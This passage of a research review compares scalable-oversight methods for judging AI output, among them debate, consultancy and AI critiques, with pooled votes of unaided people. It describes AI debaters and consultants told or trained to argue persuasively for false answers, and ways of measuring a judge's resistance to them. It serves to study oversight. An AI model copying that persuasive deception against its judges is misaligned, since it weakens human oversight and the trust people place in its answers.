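| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | AI judges | No | Yes | No | No |
| McAleese and colleagues | Yes | ? | Yes | No | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | Yes | No | ? | No | No |
| Recchia and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jain and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wen and colleagues, human critiques | Yes | Yes | No AI | Yes | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues, AI critiques | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
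| Carro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No |

Ten of the thirteen papers report the accuracy of one unaided person, and five report a pooled unaided baseline. In two of those five, people wrote the arguments or critiques, so only three compare AI help with a pool of unaided people. None of the three matched the cost of the aided and unaided judgments. Jain and colleagues came closest by setting the same cap on ratings per sentence for votes with and without the AI's evidence, but a rating with evidence may take longer.

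The question marks have different causes. Michael and colleagues recorded what judges believed before a debate, when they knew nothing about the story. McAleese and colleagues had a second contractor re-rate some answers but did not combine the two ratings. Saunders and colleagues compared how often critiques by people and by the model were helpful, which differs from the share of flaws each would find.

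Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues all scored AI models as judges but did not report the accuracy of the model that argued. Carro and colleagues left it out deliberately, noting that a debater assigned the false statement has to argue against its own knowledge, so its accuracy on the questions is not the only ability that matters.

### A comparison at equal effort

In their first experiment, Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates to answer multiple-choice questions, most of them from Chinese exams. Some people answered from scratch. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, a person read two answers and two critiques before deciding.

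A decision at that last level uses five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final judgment), so the researchers compared it with a majority vote of five people who had answered from scratch.

| Test (64 questions each) | One person from scratch | Vote of five from scratch | One person who read two answers and two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
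| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

Accuracy was higher with critiques on all five tests, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. On the civil service exam, the final judge was 16 points more accurate than one person but only two points more accurate than the vote. On mathematics, the gain was 24 points over one person and nine over the vote. Each test had 64 questions, so the lead over the vote was one to six questions.

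Counting pieces of work is a fair way to measure people's time here. Based on the paper's average times, the five steps of the critique process take about 74 minutes in total on a mathematics question, compared with 73 minutes for five people to answer from scratch and vote. On the other four tests, the critiques took slightly less time than the vote.

Reading the critiques also worked better than counting them as votes. A simple vote among the two answers and two critiques would have been right on 81.3% of the mathematics questions, nine percentage points below the accuracy of the person who read them.

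The second experiment used harder questions, with answers and critiques from two sizes of the AI model Qwen2.5. On their own, people correctly answered 43.8% of the mathematics questions and 34.4% of the English questions. After reading two answers from the larger model, they correctly answered 68.8% and 67.2%.

Wen and colleagues do not report a vote among unaided people for this experiment. In the first experiment, a vote of five raised accuracy in mathematics by more than 15 points, so a vote might have closed part of the gap here too. It could also have had no effect, or lowered accuracy if most people had chosen the same wrong option.

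### Measuring the incentive to be honest

Every result so far measures how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a method meant to keep AI honest. A judge who believes whatever the AI answers provides no oversight, but will be right whenever the AI is. In a quick check, a Claude model chose the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so such a judge would have matched that accuracy while being just as ready to believe a lie.

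They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

agent score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂)

The score is ln p₁ − ln p₂, where p₁ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p₂ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that instead. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the score is 0.29. A judge who always believes the AI has p₁ and p₂ both equal to 1, and scores zero.

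The two probabilities come from separate cases, so they need not add up to 1. They do when both debaters argue at the same time and are equally capable, because the judge then reads the same debate whichever debater is honest. The new measure therefore amounts to scoring the judge's accuracy for this kind of debate, but not for consultancy.

Rahman and colleagues' results on COVID-19 claims show how much this matters. The scores in the table are rough because they use the share of people who sided with each answer instead of the probabilities. The last row is calculated as if people's mistakes were independent.

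| Who judges | Sides with the true answer when an AI argues for it | Sides with the false answer when an AI argues for it | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unaided person | 63% | 37% | 0.53 |
| One person with a consultant | 84% | 63% | 0.29 |
| One person with a debate | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Five unaided people, by vote | 73% | 27% | 0.99 |

An unaided judge hears no argument, so the AI's reward depends only on whether it picks the answer the judge already favors. An unaided person still gives the AI more reason to be honest than a person with a consultant does, because a consultant can easily persuade someone of either answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same order in a small experiment with 100 school mathematics questions, where the AI debaters had a calculator and the AI judge didn't. The judge scored highest with debate, and did worse with consultancy than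 with no help.

They object to comparing the judge's accuracy after a debate with that of an unaided judge, who has less information. Their own measure does use the unaided judge as a baseline, since it corresponds to training an AI to agree with what people already think. A pool of unaided people can serve as a baseline in the same way, as the last row shows. Their measure therefore also needs a pooled baseline, and on these figures five independent people would still do slightly better than one person with a debate.

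The measure depends on AI models that argue honestly or dishonestly when told to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that current models may be a poor guide to how a future system would behave if it had its own reasons to deceive.

### Stronger rivals for debate

In 2024, Roger proposed open consultancy, a harder baseline than ordinary consultancy. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, an untrusted AI chooses a side and justifies it, an evaluator says how likely that side is to be correct, and the AI is rewarded for the evaluator's confidence. The AI usually picks the right answer, as ordinary assistants do, but it also learns to be as convincing as possible when it is wrong.

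Kenton and colleagues later used the same name for a version without the training. Even this version was hard to beat, and a trained one would be harder. Debate lost its advantage in average accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, and neither of the aids that Recchia and colleagues tested gave a clear overall improvement.

This objection applies to every claim that debate beats a consultant whose side the researchers assigned at random, including the claims by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues. Their results don't show that debate would beat an adviser who is usually right and has practised being persuasive.

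Recchia and colleagues add a simpler test, which is whether people using the protocol do better than they would by accepting whatever the AI says. Their own participants did not. People using the chat assistant in Bowman and colleagues' study did, although their own knowledge may explain why. McAleese and colleagues' teams of people and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so any improvement lies in the teams' lower number of invented bugs. In Wen and colleagues' second experiment, people were more accurate than the AI work they had just read in ten of twelve comparisons, but in two of those ten the difference was only about one question in 64.

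The two standards conflict. Simple deference scores zero on the agent score difference, however accurate the AI is, but Recchia and colleagues use it as the baseline to beat. As with open debate, the choice of standard depends on whether a developer wants the verdicts for their accuracy or as rewards for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* focuses on rewards, and evaluates debate mainly as a way to label them rather than as help for a person.

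### For and against a pooled baseline

The main reason to include a pooled baseline is financial. A developer can hire four more reviewers now, without building anything, so an aid should be better value than the extra reviewers. This comparison matters most for tasks that unaided people can do reasonably well given enough time, such as checking facts, researching medical questions or finding flaws in a summary.

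The argument therefore weakens the practical claims of Saunders, McAleese, Rahman, Recchia and their colleagues, who compared aided people with single unaided people when an unaided group might have done much better. It doesn't weaken Jain and colleagues' finding about hybrids in the same way, because their comparison included votes among unaided people.

Those who reject the baseline reply that oversight research is about tasks for which no number of unaided people would be enough. Wen and colleagues write that methods based on direct human assessment become untenable once AI outputs exceed what people can understand. On this view, an experiment with questions that ordinary people can answer is only a stand-in for a harder problem, and its price comparisons provide no evidence about that problem.

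This reply holds for the experiments by Michael, Khan and their colleagues in which the story was hidden, because unaided people would gain little by voting. It also holds for Bowman and colleagues' result on timed story questions, where pooling hardly helped unaided people.

But the reply works only if the stand-in resembles the real problem. Researchers usually design these experiments using a method called sandwiching, which Carro and colleagues describe as involving three parties: a non-expert who needs help, an AI that can do the task but may not be trustworthy, and an expert whose answers serve as the reference. The experiment makes sense only if the non-expert would fail without help.

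A pooled baseline helps check whether a task is a good model of one that people can't judge. If single non-experts score 65% but a vote of five scores 85%, the group already had much of the necessary knowledge, and the task is a poor model. If the vote stays near chance, the researchers have much better grounds for saying that people need the aid. This is a reason to report the pooled baseline even for people who think it is irrelevant to the future of oversight.

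The check can mislead when researchers have selected people or questions to produce mistakes. Carro and colleagues did this with good reason, to measure how often a debate misleads people as well as how often it corrects them. But their low unaided vote is weak evidence of how a group of ordinary reviewers would do on unfamiliar science.

### Voting and discussion among AI models

Researchers who combine AI models have argued over the same baseline for several years, and they now often compare methods using equal amounts of compute. In the method they call multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Unlike in the debates described so far, nobody assigns the models sides, and a vote usually decides the final answer instead of a judge.

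*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this kind of discussion with a simple vote on the models' first answers, using five copies of the same small model. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 models. It compared three rounds of discussion among three copies of a model with a vote on nine separate answers, so that both methods produced nine answers. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models judge whether other models' solutions were correct.

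| Experiment | One model | Discussion | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen model | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama model | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, average of 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best result of each kind | 89.6% | 87.0% | 89.6% |

For Choi and colleagues, the table shows the best of nine forms of discussion. The vote scored higher on average, even though it needed less computation because it used only the answers the models gave before discussion. Discussion scored higher on some individual tests. With the Qwen model, for example, it reached 81.6% on professional medicine questions, compared with 79.4% for the vote.

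In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, discussion was clearly better than one model working alone but no better than a vote among nine separate answers. Discussion also took 1.6 times as long and required the models to process 3.4 times as much text, because they had to reread each other's answers in every round. Without the vote for comparison, a four-point gain that came from having more answers would have looked like an effect of discussion.

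Across 80 teams of three different models, discussion was still about one point less accurate than a vote among the same models. The teams corrected 64% of the wrong majority answers they started with, but nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange of answers, and voting was an equally good use of the same budget.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion did slightly better than voting on average. Losses on some questions cancelled many of the gains on others.

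The experiment by Laddha and colleagues is the closest to a reviewer's work, because its models judged answers instead of solving problems. The best discussion was 0.8 points less accurate than the same model working alone, and the best three-model vote was only 0.06 points more accurate than the best single judge. The best judges shared most of their mistakes, so voting could correct few of them. The experiment did not give votes and discussions equal resources, and the judges could see a reference answer, which reviewers of new AI outputs don't have.

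Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason why discussion adds so little. They treat each model's opinion as a set of counts. Suppose a model has six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from models like itself. On average three are right and two are wrong, which brings its counts to nine and six, still 60%. A single discussion may move the model either way, but on average its chance of giving the right answer stays the same. Such a process is called a martingale.

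The calculation assumes that a model reacts only to how many others chose each answer. If one model presents a proof that the others can check, its right answer should outweigh four wrong ones. Choi and colleagues found that discussion improved when they changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence. Debate as an oversight aid is meant to do the same by making each side expose the other's mistakes.

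These results are therefore more relevant to whether reviewers should talk to each other than to whether they should have AI help. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, whereas an aid can give a reviewer evidence they lacked. Ferreira and colleagues note that oversight experiments have found the clearest benefits from debate in that situation. Their proposal that any new form of debate should have to beat a vote with the same budget still applies to oversight aids.

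Their study also shows that a fault in the experiment can make an aid look worse than it is, even when the baseline is fair. Some discussions grew longer than the models could take in, and the software cut them off without an error message. Discussion appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting before the researchers corrected this, and level with it afterwards.

### How to calculate a missing baseline

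Researchers can often calculate a pooled unaided baseline without running another experiment if several unaided people answered each item. For each item, they draw a few of those answers at random, take the majority, repeat this many times and average the results. They then average across items.

Suppose seven unaided people judged each of three items. There are 35 possible panels of three people, few enough to check them all.

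| Item | People who were right, out of 7 | Panels of three that vote correctly, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 35 |
| Second | 4 | 22 |
| Third | 2 | 5 |

The average person is right 62% of the time, and the average panel is right 59%. Condorcet's formula predicts 68% for a panel from the same individual average. The resampled panel figure is lower because it reflects the third item, which most people got wrong.

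Each answer in a panel should come from a different person. If the program can draw the same answer twice, one person gets two votes, which couldn't happen in a real panel. A study therefore needs unaided answers from at least five people per item to estimate a vote of five. Repeating the draw thousands of times makes the average more stable, but it can't make up for a small number of items or participants. Researchers should also resample the items to show the uncertainty that remains.

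To pool unaided judgments, researchers need each person's answer to each item, the right answer, and a code that identifies the person. On questions with more than two options, they need the answer itself and not only whether it was right, because wrong votes may be split among several options. They can match costs if the time spent was recorded, and can test weighted votes if people rated their confidence. Where people list flaws, researchers would combine the lists instead of taking a vote.

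Khan, Recchia, Rahman and their respective colleagues each collected enough unaided answers to pool them by vote, but did not report the result. Recchia and colleagues' second study had ten unaided people, enough to form 252 different panels of five for every question. Rahman and colleagues could compare panels of believers, panels of skeptics and mixed panels. Saunders and colleagues can't pool answers this way because they have only one unaided answer per summary.

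*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the clearest case of public data, links to the data and code for all its experiments. Carro and colleagues also came close to the method described here by forming groups of three after the experiments were over, but they placed each person in only one group. Averaging over every possible group would make better use of the answers. If the 324 participants were spread evenly over the 100 subtopics, though, each subtopic had only about three people, too few to estimate a vote of five. Recchia and colleagues obtained and reanalyzed Bowman and colleagues' data.

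Resampling could also help explain why Jain and colleagues give two different figures for the same unaided vote. If the cause is how they handled ties, panels of exactly three or five people would avoid the problem, because an odd number of people can't tie on a yes-or-no question. Resampling would also show how much accuracy each additional reviewer adds, which can't be seen from a single figure.

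If reviewers' time is recorded, panels can be sized to use equal total time. At the speeds recorded in that study, three reviewers with evidence use about as much total time as five without it, so a fair comparison would be between aided panels of three and unaided panels of five. If reviewers with evidence were slower only because their sentences were harder, both panels should have three people.
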